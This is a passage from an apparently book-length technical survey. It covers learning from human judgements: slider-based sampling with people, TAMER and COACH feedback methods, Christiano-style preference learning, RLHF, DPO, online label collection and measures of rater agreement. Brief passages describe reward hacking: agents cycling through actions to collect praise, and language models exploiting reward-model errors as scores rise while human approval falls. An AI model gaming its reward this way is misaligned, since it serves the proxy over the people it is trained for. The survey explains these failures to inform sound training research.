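The program can also ask several people to set the same slider and pass their average answer to the next step. If individual answers follow a bell curve around the best position with a standard deviation of 10, the average of ten answers has a standard deviation of 10/√10, or about 3.2. This average varies as much as one answer from a rater with ten times the γ, so the chain samples in proportion to exp(10γu) and concentrates much more strongly on the best outputs. As the number of answers per step grows, the randomness disappears and the chain becomes an optimiser that adjusts one number at a time.

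A designer can therefore use one answer per step to get more varied outputs, or combine many answers per step to get better ones. Averaging can fail if the answers form two clusters, because the average may fall between them at a position nobody chose. Harrison and colleagues also tried passing on the position where the answers were densest, which avoids this problem.

### Colours, chords and faces

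Their colour study compared two-way choices, single slider answers and averages of ten slider answers. In all, 422 participants produced colours for eight words, including "lavender" and "eggshell", by changing hue, saturation and lightness. The study ran five chains of 30 steps for every word with each method, which took 1,200 answers for each of the first two methods and 12,000 for the third. Another 322 people rated how well the colours matched the words. Colours from averaged answers were rated highest, followed by those from single slider answers and then those from two-way choices.

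These ratings favour optimisers, since a method that produced the same perfect lavender every time would score very well. Harrison and colleagues therefore had people rate 4,000 random colours as well, to estimate the full range that fitted each word. Two-way choices had produced clusters in the wrong places, such as red for "grass" and blue for "lemon", rather than just exploring this range more widely. Averaging had narrowed the slider samples to a single sharp peak.

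For some qualities, the outputs that people accept fall into many separate groups. When 134 people adjusted three-note chords to sound as pleasant as possible, the samples clustered around many combinations of notes familiar from Western music, including the major triad. An optimiser would have returned only one of these chords. The whole programme, which also covered emotional speech and faces, included 25 experiments with 5,178 participants.

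For the faces, the researchers reduced the latent space of the image generator StyleGAN to ten sliders, one for each of the main ways in which its images vary. In the main experiment, 293 people in the United States adjusted faces to look "serious", "trustworthy" or one of four other adjectives. Each adjective had three chains of 50 steps, and each step averaged five answers. Ratings by other people showed that one pass through the ten sliders was enough to capture the adjective. Because the experiment used so much averaging and so few chains, it is better evidence that the method finds suitable faces than that it covers the whole range of them.

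The faces also reflected the participants' stereotypes and the biases in StyleGAN's training images. Harrison and colleagues warn against using such samples to train other models, unless the researcher makes clear that the purpose is to study stereotypes.

### Random steps along listeners' gradients

Gradient methods can also produce samples if a random step accompanies each step uphill. Ueda, Takamichi and colleagues (2023), in *HumanDiffusion*, applied this to the Japanese vowel from HumanGAN, whose generator tends to collapse onto a single voice if training continues. Their program repeatedly changes a voice x by the formula

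next x = x + (ε²/2) × ∇log D(x) + ε × r

where D(x) is again the voice's naturalness, ε sets the step size, and r is a random draw from a bell curve. The gradient term pulls voices towards greater naturalness, and the random term scatters them. After enough small steps the two balance, and each voice appears in proportion to its naturalness. A voice that scores 0.8 appears twice as often as one that scores 0.4. The spread therefore depends on how listeners use the scale, rather than on how inconsistent they are.

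The gradient of log D is the gradient of D divided by D, so the program needs a measure of how natural a voice sounds as well as which changes would improve it. Listeners therefore rated both voices in each pair on sliders from 0 to 1, instead of only comparing them. The researchers took 100 recorded voices, picked three points around each, and made 20 pairs of perturbed voices at every point. They divided the resulting 6,000 pairs among 150 listeners, then trained a neural network on the ratings to predict naturalness and its gradient at any point. The program generated 200 voices by following the network's predictions and adding random steps, without further ratings from listeners.

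The generated voices had variances of 9.2 and 8.9 in the two dimensions, compared with 1 for real speech, so they spread about three times as widely in each. Forty other listeners rated the generated voices 69 out of 100 for naturalness on average, slightly below the 73 for real voices.

The width of this range depended on both the listeners and a setting the researchers chose. The estimated gradient vanished far from real speech, as it can in HumanGAN, and the sampling settled down only after the researchers added a pull towards the recordings. They chose the strength of this pull, and a weaker one would probably have given a wider range. The published step size, ε = 0.0001, also can't be right, because even 100,000 random steps would then typically move a voice by only about 0.03 in each dimension, far too little to raise the variance from 1 to 9.

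For comparison, Ueda and colleagues trained a HumanGAN generator, which collapsed as expected. To save money, they used the gradients their network had already learned instead of asking new listeners in each round, and they ran 10,000 rounds, compared with four in the original experiment. This shows what the random steps contribute when both methods follow the same gradients, but it does not compare the two complete procedures. The data also had only two dimensions, and the team left higher-dimensional data to future work.

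### Recent uses, with people and with models as judges

The slider method has since worked with a more modern speech synthesiser. In *Giving Robots a Voice* (van Rijn, Mertes and colleagues, 2024), 803 people created voices to match pictures of 175 robots. Five of the eight sliders changed the synthesiser's description of the speaker, and the others controlled the speed and added robotic effects. Each step combined five people's answers. Another 142 people confirmed that the voices fitted the robots better as the chains progressed, until the improvement levelled off. The sliders selected voices the synthesiser could already produce, and its weights stayed the same.

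Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, studied GPT-4 by putting it in the rater's place. They repeated part of the colour study, giving the model colours as numerical codes. For most words, two-way choices gave the closest match to people's colours, although the Gibbs version converged faster. Even these matches were poor, with distances from 0.81 to 0.98 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The small number of samples probably inflated the distances.

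*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) used the image generator FLUX and four newer models that can judge images. When given a slider, the judging models tended to move it back and forth in tiny steps. The program therefore changed one slider at a time and offered two options to choose between, which combines the two methods used with people. Each model made 20,000 choices for every target, such as "intelligent" or "beautiful", which is too many for a human rater. On average, the models most strongly associated eyeglasses with intelligence. All four were also less likely to choose faces further along a slider labelled "East Asian" as the more trustworthy or intelligent, so the method can expose biases that direct questions may miss.

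None of these projects trained the generator or the judge, and nobody appears to have trained a large model with Markov chain Monte Carlo with People, Gibbs Sampling with People or HumanDiffusion. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) came closer in an earlier experiment with a very small network, described in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*. They asked people to guess the colour of a hidden square in a four-by-four grid, and passed the completed grid to the next person. They then trained a reinforcement-learning agent to uncover the red squares in the resulting patterns. People did better on these patterns than on similar ones generated by a neural network, but the agent did worse on the human patterns, even though it had trained only on them. It became more human-like when the team also trained it to predict representations of people's descriptions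 of the patterns.

### Keeping variety in language models

The idea of proportional sampling has reached larger models by another route, in which developers change the training objective instead of running a chain. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives variety its own weight, α, separate from the penalty for leaving the starting model. In the two-response case, a response's ideal probability becomes proportional to

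(starting probability)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

Ordinary RLHF is the case where α equals β. When α is 1 and the starting probabilities are equal, a response that 80% of raters prefer appears 80% of the time.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reward maximisation itself causes the loss of variety, because the usual objective amplifies whatever a model already produces often. A frequent response earns its reward more often than an equally good rare one, so training reinforces it more and its lead grows. The paper proposes scaling up the rewards of rare outputs to compensate. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) has a similar aim for outputs that vary continuously, and tests whether they appear in proportion to their reward.

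Slocum and colleagues tested their method on Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, using a dataset of human comparisons. The method produced more varied responses than ordinary preference training, and lost less quality than the usual remedy of choosing each word more randomly. But quality fell as α approached 1, which gives fully proportional sampling, and the best results came from values between β and 1. The researchers suspect that errors in the data are partly responsible, since a model that reproduces every minority choice in proportion also reproduces the raters' mistakes. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons, and much of that disagreement was probably random.

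## Human reward in reinforcement learning

A rater can judge a voice or a picture as a finished thing, but a robot or a game-playing program makes a long series of decisions, and its success may depend on something it did much earlier. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train such a system, which researchers call an agent. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, such as the image from a robot's camera, and takes an action, such as turning left. Its policy sets the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time.

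A computer can supply a reward at every step when the goal has a formula, as a video game's score does, but a person can't. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari video games for 50 million time steps per run, or more than 900 hours of play. Robots can also act too fast for anyone to comment on each action. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, while people take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react. A method that learns from people therefore has to use each human judgement for many steps.

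### Predicting a trainer's feedback

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people watch an agent and press one key for approval or another for disapproval. Their method, TAMER, relies on a difference between human feedback and ordinary reward. When a game's score rises, the algorithm has to work out which of many earlier actions deserves the credit. But an attentive trainer who approves of a move in the puzzle game Tetris has already considered how it will affect the next few pieces, so the approval is a direct label on the move.

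TAMER fits a model that predicts the trainer's feedback for any action in any state, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up future rewards. After each key press, it moves its prediction for the recent action part of the way towards the feedback. If the trainer presses nothing, TAMER does not update the model, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

In fast tasks, the program also has to estimate which action the trainer meant. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. The program treated each key press as referring to a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with all moments in that range equally likely. If the press came at the end of a time step, the current action got no credit, the one before it got 25%, and the two before that got 37.5% each.

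Nine people trained Tetris agents that cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. A published agent that learned from the game's own score cleared 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games, but the best automatic methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after 3,000 games or more. Most of the trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. In Mountain Car, the human-trained agents led for the first five attempts, and then a well-tuned standard algorithm caught up. In both tasks, human feedback produced a decent policy very quickly, but a programmed reward was better for perfecting one. Knox and Stone proposed using human feedback first and then the programmed reward.

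### When praise fades

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog that had to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Participants watched it for three rounds and gave feedback on every step, from −50 for a mild electric shock to 50 for praise and treats. In the first two rounds, the dog either walked through the forbidden squares, took a safe but roundabout route or took the best route. In the third, it always took the roundabout route. Participants who had seen it cross the forbidden squares gave the first step of the third round an average of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had already seen the roundabout route twice and −10.8 from those who had seen the best route. Since the step was the same in every case, people were judging it against what they had come to expect.

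Reinforcement-learning researchers have a name for this kind of verdict. The advantage of an action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, and V(s) is what it can expect if it follows its policy from the start. Suppose that a robot should stay where it is, and that staying is worth 10 and driving forward 0. If the robot stays 20% of the time, V is 2 and the advantage of staying is 8. Once it stays 90% of the time, V is 9 and the advantage is 1. When it always stays, the advantage is zero. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage will praise staying strongly, then faintly, then not at all, although staying is as good as ever.

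Fading praise can cause TAMER to choose the wrong action, because it treats praise as a fixed property of the action. Suppose it predicts a reward of 8 for staying and 5 for driving forward, which the trainer has praised in a similar scene. The trainer now praises staying only faintly, with a reward of 1, which is 7 below the prediction. If TAMER corrects half the error, its prediction for staying drops to 4.5, below the 5 for driving forward. The robot therefore drives off just after the trainer has praised it for staying.

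MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real robot. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay when a pink ball was in view, then taught it to drive forward when only a cylinder was in view. When both objects were in view, it correctly stayed. After they rewarded it once for staying, more weakly than before, it drove forward.

Silence would not have had this effect, since TAMER ignores it. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that takes human feedback as its reward would count silence as a reward of zero, so it would come to rate an action that had stopped earning praise no higher than one that had never earned any. Such an algorithm can also learn to repeat a cycle of actions to collect more reward. If a trainer praises a dog for returning to the path, the dog can earn more praise by repeatedly leaving the path and returning.

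COACH, the method that MacGlashan and colleagues proposed, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. It changes each weight of the policy by

learning rate × feedback × (slope of the action's probability / the action's probability)

where the slope shows how the probability of the action changes with that weight. Any positive feedback therefore makes the action more probable, however faint the praise, and any negative feedback makes it less probable. Dividing by the probability compensates for the fact that the trainer sees common actions more often. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that the policy settles at a local optimum, which no small change can improve, if the feedback equals the advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves a similar result for a version that spreads feedback over earlier actions. Real trainers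 can only estimate the advantage, since they can watch what the agent does but cannot see its probabilities.

The robot's trainer had buttons for +1, −1 and +4. The program applied all feedback to actions from at least 0.2 seconds earlier. The effect of +1 or −1 halved for about every half-second further back, but the effect of +4 took nearly four minutes to halve, so it could reward a whole sequence of behaviour. The trainer could therefore use a technique from animal training. He or she first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a single +4, which taught it to go to the cylinder without the ball. The robot learned this and four other behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only the three simplest with TAMER. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked, so an ordinary user might take longer. *Deep Reinforcement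 Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later applied the same rule to a slower task, in which the agent acted about once a second.

### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

COACH learns only while someone is giving feedback, which Christiano and colleagues considered impractical for tasks that take thousands of hours of experience to learn. Like Knox and Stone, they trained a model to predict human judgements. But they asked people for comparisons instead of praise, and used the model's predictions as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, which does add up future rewards.

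Their system runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the agent acts, and a standard algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the predicted reward. In the second, the program cuts clips of one or two seconds from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a rater in pairs. The rater picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell", and the program discards the "can't tell" pairs. The third process fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far. This model is a neural network that predicts a reward for each time step.

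The fit uses the Bradley–Terry formula and treats the sum of a clip's predicted rewards over all its steps as the clip's utility. Training lowers the loss, −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice. If the two clips' totals are 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picks the first clip and 1.31 when the rater picks the second. The rater never says which moment made a clip better, so training has to use choices across many clips to find step rewards whose totals explain those choices.

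Christiano and colleagues adjusted the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for careless mistakes. Under the original formula, a rater almost never prefers a much worse clip, but real raters sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. The researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random, so the model gives each clip at least a 5% chance of being preferred, and one mistake cannot distort it much. They also trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and averaged their predictions. To choose queries, the program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those on which the three models disagreed most.

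### Robots, games and a backflip

The tests covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, all of which have a programmed reward. The researchers hid this reward from the agent and used it only to measure results. Contractors given a short description of each task answered 700 queries per robot task and 5,500 per game, spending three to five seconds on each. Each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. For the games, the researchers asked contractors to play for five minutes first, then to choose the clip "in which better things happen".

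Robots trained with 700 answers did nearly as well as those trained on the programmed reward. In the Ant task, human answers worked better than simulated answers that always favoured the clip with the higher programmed reward. The contractors' instructions put standing upright first, which was a useful intermediate goal. Raters helped in a similar way in the racing game Enduro. A randomly acting agent rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns points to learn from, but raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The agent trained on their judgements outperformed one trained on the game's own score with the same kind of algorithm.

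The other games were harder. Training on human answers often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated ones, perhaps because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another or worked in bursts that covered only part of the training. In Qbert, the agent that learned from people never got past the first level, and the researchers suspect that short clips were too confusing to judge. In Space Invaders and Breakout, even error-free simulated answers never matched the programmed reward. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, so small differences between tasks may be due to chance.

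All these tasks already had programmed rewards, so solving them did not require human raters. A simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips better demonstrates the method's purpose, because nobody had written a reward for backflips. Teaching it took 900 queries and less than an hour of one researcher's time.

The raters saw only about 0.6% of the training. They answered 5,500 queries, each with two clips, which together covered 275,000 of the 50 million time steps in a run. The reward model scored the rest, so each answer helped to guide about 9,000 steps. Christiano and colleagues calculated that a game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so reducing the number of answers needed would have saved little money.

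In one test, the program asked all its queries at the start of training. In Pong, a game like table tennis, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going endlessly. The early clips came from an agent playing at random, so the reward model learned only part of the game from them. In the full system, the program kept asking about the agent's latest behaviour, at a gradually falling rate. For the Atari games, it also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that old clips would not outweigh new ones.

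### The procedure for language models

For a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole response usually counts as one action, which receives a single score. The model can already write fluent text before any rater sees its work, so it does not have to start from random behaviour. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues to the kind of model behind ChatGPT in 2022.

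Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual form of RLHF, which has three steps. Developers first train the model to imitate example responses. They then sample pairs of responses from this model, ask people which they prefer, and fit a reward model to the answers with the same Bradley–Terry loss that Christiano and colleagues used. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise

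reward model's score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over the responses the model now produces, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. The penalty discourages the model from moving to responses very different from those the raters compared.

People often say how much better a response is as well as which is better, but the Bradley–Terry loss ignores how much. The developers of the language model Llama 2 subtracted a margin from the difference in scores before calculating the loss, with a margin of 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, a response that already scores 3 higher is treated as if the two scores were equal, so training keeps pushing them apart. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that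 such margins are guesses. Their method learns from the data how large a difference in scores usually leads raters to choose each grade, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". On new comparisons, it predicted the raters' grade to within one level about 85% of the time.

### Training on the preferences directly

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, can do without a separate reward model because of a mathematical property of the RLHF objective. If a language model has reached the ideal balance between the reward and the penalty, the probability of each response is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). This equation can be solved for the reward:

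reward = β × log(current probability / starting probability) + constant

The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses. Chen and colleagues call the remaining term the model's implicit reward. DPO puts the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the language model's weights to lower that loss, so the model learns to predict the raters' choices through its own probabilities.

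Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit rewards then differ by 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, which predicts that only 53% of raters would choose the preferred response. To predict 73%, the ratio between the two probabilities would have to grow about 22,000-fold. Changes of this size are possible because the probability of a long response is the product of the probabilities of hundreds of words or parts of words, so small changes in each can multiply into a large one.

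In DPO, each human comparison adjusts weights that affect all the model's responses, and the same pair is used repeatedly if training passes through the data more than once. A reward model can score millions of new responses that no rater has seen, so the language model can generate new responses during training and be updated according to whether they are predicted to be better. Basic DPO learns only from the responses already in the dataset.

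### Why old comparisons stop fitting

Both methods can use a fixed set of preferences, although the model changes as it trains. Ackermann and colleagues argue that this is a problem even with unlimited labels. Suppose that people like summaries of about 100 words best, and that the starting model writes between 20 and 80 words. Longer summaries are better within this range, so a reward model that can only represent a straight line would learn that every extra word helps. Reinforcement learning would then lengthen the summaries to 200 words and beyond. Even a million more comparisons of short summaries would not correct the reward model, but a few comparisons of 100-word and 200-word summaries would.

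Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, but Ackermann and colleagues' argument assumes only that the reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly. It must then make errors somewhere, and fitting it to the starting model's responses puts those errors on responses that the starting model seldom produces but the trained model may produce often.

Their remedy reuses the old answers. It gives each comparison a weight equal to

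(current / starting probability of response 1) × (current / starting probability of response 2)

and periodically refits the reward model. If both responses have become three times as probable, their comparison counts nine times as much. If both are a third as probable, it counts a ninth as much. In the example of the summaries, this would emphasise comparisons between the longest ones, where the benefit of extra length is already shrinking. In experiments with summaries and chatbot responses, the method outperformed both standard RLHF and DPO without any new labels. However, it can only reweight what raters have already compared. If the dataset contains no summary longer than 80 words, no weighting will reveal that people dislike 200.

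Asking raters new questions during training (online RLHF) avoids this limit but delays training while they answer. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the delay by updating the model less often, so that many raters can answer a batch of questions in parallel.

### How many labels online collection saves

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report the largest reduction so far in the number of human comparisons needed. They trained versions of Gemma, a Google language model with 9 billion weights, and measured how often each version's responses beat those of the starting model. Standard RLHF, with all its comparisons collected beforehand, needed more than 200,000 to reach a win rate that their online method reached with fewer than 20,000.

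Their program updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 small additional networks that give slightly different predictions, and the program selects the pair on which their predicted probabilities vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, one pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between these would teach the model almost nothing. The program instead selected "positive" and "Neutral".

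In online training, earlier versions of the program improved for a while and then collapsed. In each update, the program reinforces a response according to its predicted chance of beating a rival, minus one half, so a response that is likely to lose gets a negative signal. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the collapse without slowing learning.

All the choices in this experiment came from a simulated rater, a larger reward model that Google had trained on real human feedback. It drew its answers from the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learning program also assumes, and it also scored the final results. Real people fit the formula less well, and updating after every 64 answers would mean stopping more than 300 times to wait for them. The tenfold saving is therefore probably an upper estimate of the saving with human raters. Asghari and colleagues also predict a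 thousandfold saving at one million choices, but they get this figure by extending the curve for standard RLHF to a billion choices, about 5,000 times more than they tested. They report that earlier studies found savings of two to five times.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or improved on existing datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels. Its program drew responses from 30 language models and chose pairs in which one response was likely to be much better than the other, which is nearly the opposite of asking about close calls. The program learns less about people's preferences from such a pair, because it can often predict the answer, but the pair gives the language model being trained a clear example of what to do and what to avoid. An AI rater answered the queries, so this saving also remains untested with people.

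In contrast, Oh, Lee and colleagues (*Random Is Hard to Beat*, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing pairs carefully. They trained models with up to 7 billion weights using an online form of DPO, in which other models judge the latest responses against each other. Choosing pairs by uncertainty and predicted difference gave about the same win rates as choosing at random, but made each cycle take about 20 times as long. Careful choice did make training steadier for the weakest model, Gemma-2B. With one of the judges, random choice lowered that model's scores on general tests by an average of 9.6 points because some runs collapsed, while careful choice left them unchanged.

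These results conflict less than they seem to. Oh and colleagues compared two online methods, so their experiment measures only the benefit of choosing the pairs. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving combines that benefit with the benefit of asking about the model's current responses. They found that choosing pairs by uncertainty helped further, but they estimated the uncertainty with a separate reward model containing 100 networks, and online methods without a reward model did much worse in their tests. Christiano and colleagues had already found that choosing clips by disagreement among three reward models worsened performance on some tasks. The evidence for asking about the model's current responses is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular way of choosing among them.

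### Where a reward model is least reliable

People can judge a response unlike any they have seen before, but a reward model can only extrapolate from the responses that raters compared. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong. The score can then keep rising while people's opinion of the responses stays level or falls, which is called overoptimisation.

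Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training data. Because these come from the same source as the training data, the test can miss errors the reward model makes on the trained language model's responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the gap that matters as the difference between the reward model's accuracy on the labelled responses and its accuracy on the trained language model's responses. Measuring the second accuracy requires new human judgements. According to the book, a high average can also hide failures on one kind of prompt or for a minority of raters.

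*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) measured a similar gap between datasets. It trained strong models on low-quality preference labels and tested them on comparisons from other datasets. Models that appeared to succeed on data like their training set often failed on the other datasets. Training seemed to have replaced some of their general knowledge with features specific to the first dataset. Penalising large changes to their original internal representations reduced the damage.

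Some qualities can also be checked automatically, such as whether the answer to a calculation is correct. Such checks do not depend on what raters saw, so they can expose a reward model's mistakes as well as supply a reward themselves. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to look for responses that receive an unusually high reward but weak support from independent checks, and to test the trained model on something other than the reward model used to train it.

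## Random error and disagreement among raters

Methods that learn from people also have to handle conflicting answers. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), three people chose the better of two Japanese or Spanish versions of a spoken English sentence. All three agreed in only 53% of 1,162 comparisons, where random choices would agree 25% of the time.

Raters can disagree because one of them is inconsistent, less skilled or not paying attention, or because they like different things. Collecting more answers helps with inconsistency, and better recruitment helps with skill and carelessness. Neither removes differences in taste, so the right remedy depends on the cause of the disagreement.

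### Telling the causes apart

The simplest test of consistency is to ask someone the same question again. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeats in PRISM, a dataset of scores that people gave to chatbot responses. One rater gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The median rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to more than half of the pairs of very similar items they had seen. Across all raters, the share was only 20%, so the people who supplied most of these pairs must have been much more consistent than the median rater.

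Wording also changes people's answers. For the PluriHarms dataset, people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a paraphrase of it. Among pairs of scores for requests with the same meaning, 17% differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that some raters have no opinion to report and make one up because the form requires it. They cite Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

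Researchers measure raters' skill using items with known answers. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, to mark which images showed a given thing, such as a lizard. The workers were wrong 13% of the time, although the researchers had picked unambiguous things. This figure includes errors from both lack of skill and carelessness. Very easy questions help to separate the two, because anyone who reads them should get them right.

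No test question can detect a difference of taste, since neither person is wrong. Repeated questions can. If everyone had the same taste and all errors were random, raters would contradict their own earlier answers as often as they contradict each other. Suppose that two people disagree on 40% of comparisons. If each also reverses 40% of their own choices when asked again, the disagreement is probably random. If each reverses only 5%, most of it comes from lasting differences between them. (People who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.)

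Even a lasting disagreement between raters may come from unclear instructions. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Each will answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the problem, but clearer instructions could solve it.

### Measuring agreement

The share of items on which two raters give the same answer overstates how much they have in common, because some answers match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

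κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants that deal with several speakers, people judged whether responses met specific criteria. They agreed 79.3% of the time and passed about 62% of the items. Two people who each passed 62% at random would agree on 0.62² + 0.38², or about 53%, of the items, so kappa is (0.793 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or 0.56. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger groups, and weighted kappa counts a large disagreement on a graded scale more heavily than a small one.

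Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. If two raters each pass 95% of items and agree on 90%, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is slightly negative even though they rarely disagree.

Agreement also differs from accuracy. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of two-way questions; both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. The votes in *SpeechCritic* imply 69% agreement between any two raters. In *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025), three people choosing between descriptions of a sound had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.41 to 0.45. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among people comparing language-model responses, above the 60–75% it gives for comparison.

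Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons of language-model responses, but they calculated it after removing much of the disagreement. Three to five people judged each pair. The team kept the three judgements closest to one another, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two steps on the scale. This kind of selection raises agreement whatever the raters' quality. If five people answer a two-way question by tossing coins, at least three always agree. The figure is a fair description of the labels in the finished dataset, but a poor guide to how often two people agree about a response.

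### What repetition buys

If raters make independent errors and each is more often right than wrong, the majority is right more often than any one of them. With three raters who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right in 78.4% of cases.

| One rater is right | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
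|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 54% | 55% | 56% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |

The number of votes needed for the majority to be right 95% of the time is approximately

n = 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

where p is the share of people who prefer the better output. If p is 73%, about 10 votes are enough. If p is 52.5%, it takes more than 1,000. In the Bradley–Terry model these shares correspond to utility gaps of 1 and 0.1, so repetition settles clear differences cheaply and small ones hardly at all.

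In *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a test of generated dialogue, an automatic judge agreed with individual raters 65–73% of the time, depending on the quality being judged, and with the raters' most common answer 66–82% of the time. The most common answer is easier to match because it is less noisy, but the figures for it also leave out cases where no two raters gave the same answer, which were probably among the hardest.

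The table also assumes that one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n raters is only as precise as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten raters are worth 10/2.8, or about 3.6. A hundred are worth 4.8, and no number of raters is worth more than five. Beyond ten or so, a developer would gain more from finding raters whose errors differ than from adding similar ones.

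Shared training is one likely source of correlation between raters' errors. Collecting more ratings does not remove an error that all raters share completely. Two companies supplied the raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. One company's raters most often called a response "better", while the other's stayed near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, although the two groups also judged different material.

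### Estimating the answers and the raters together

A majority vote gives a careful expert and a guesser the same weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method, first used on medical data, that works out whom to trust without any known answers. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyse a simple version for two-way questions, which runs as follows:

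1. Make a first estimate of the answers. The share of raters who chose A can serve as the probability that A is right.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by averaging the probabilities of the answers they gave. Someone whose three answers currently have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 gets an accuracy of 0.7.
3. Estimate the answers again. Start with even odds, multiply them by accuracy/(1 − accuracy) for each rater who chose A, and divide by the same ratio for each who chose B.
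4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when the estimates hardly change.

Suppose a rater with an accuracy of 0.9 chooses A and two raters with an accuracy of 0.6 choose B. The odds for A are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, so the method gives A a probability of 80%, whereas a majority vote would choose B.

The full method estimates separate error rates for each true answer, so it can show that someone overlooks a third of the lizards but almost never reports one that isn't there. An accuracy estimate of exactly 1 would let one person permanently overrule everybody else, so Gao and Zhou keep the estimates away from 0 and 1.

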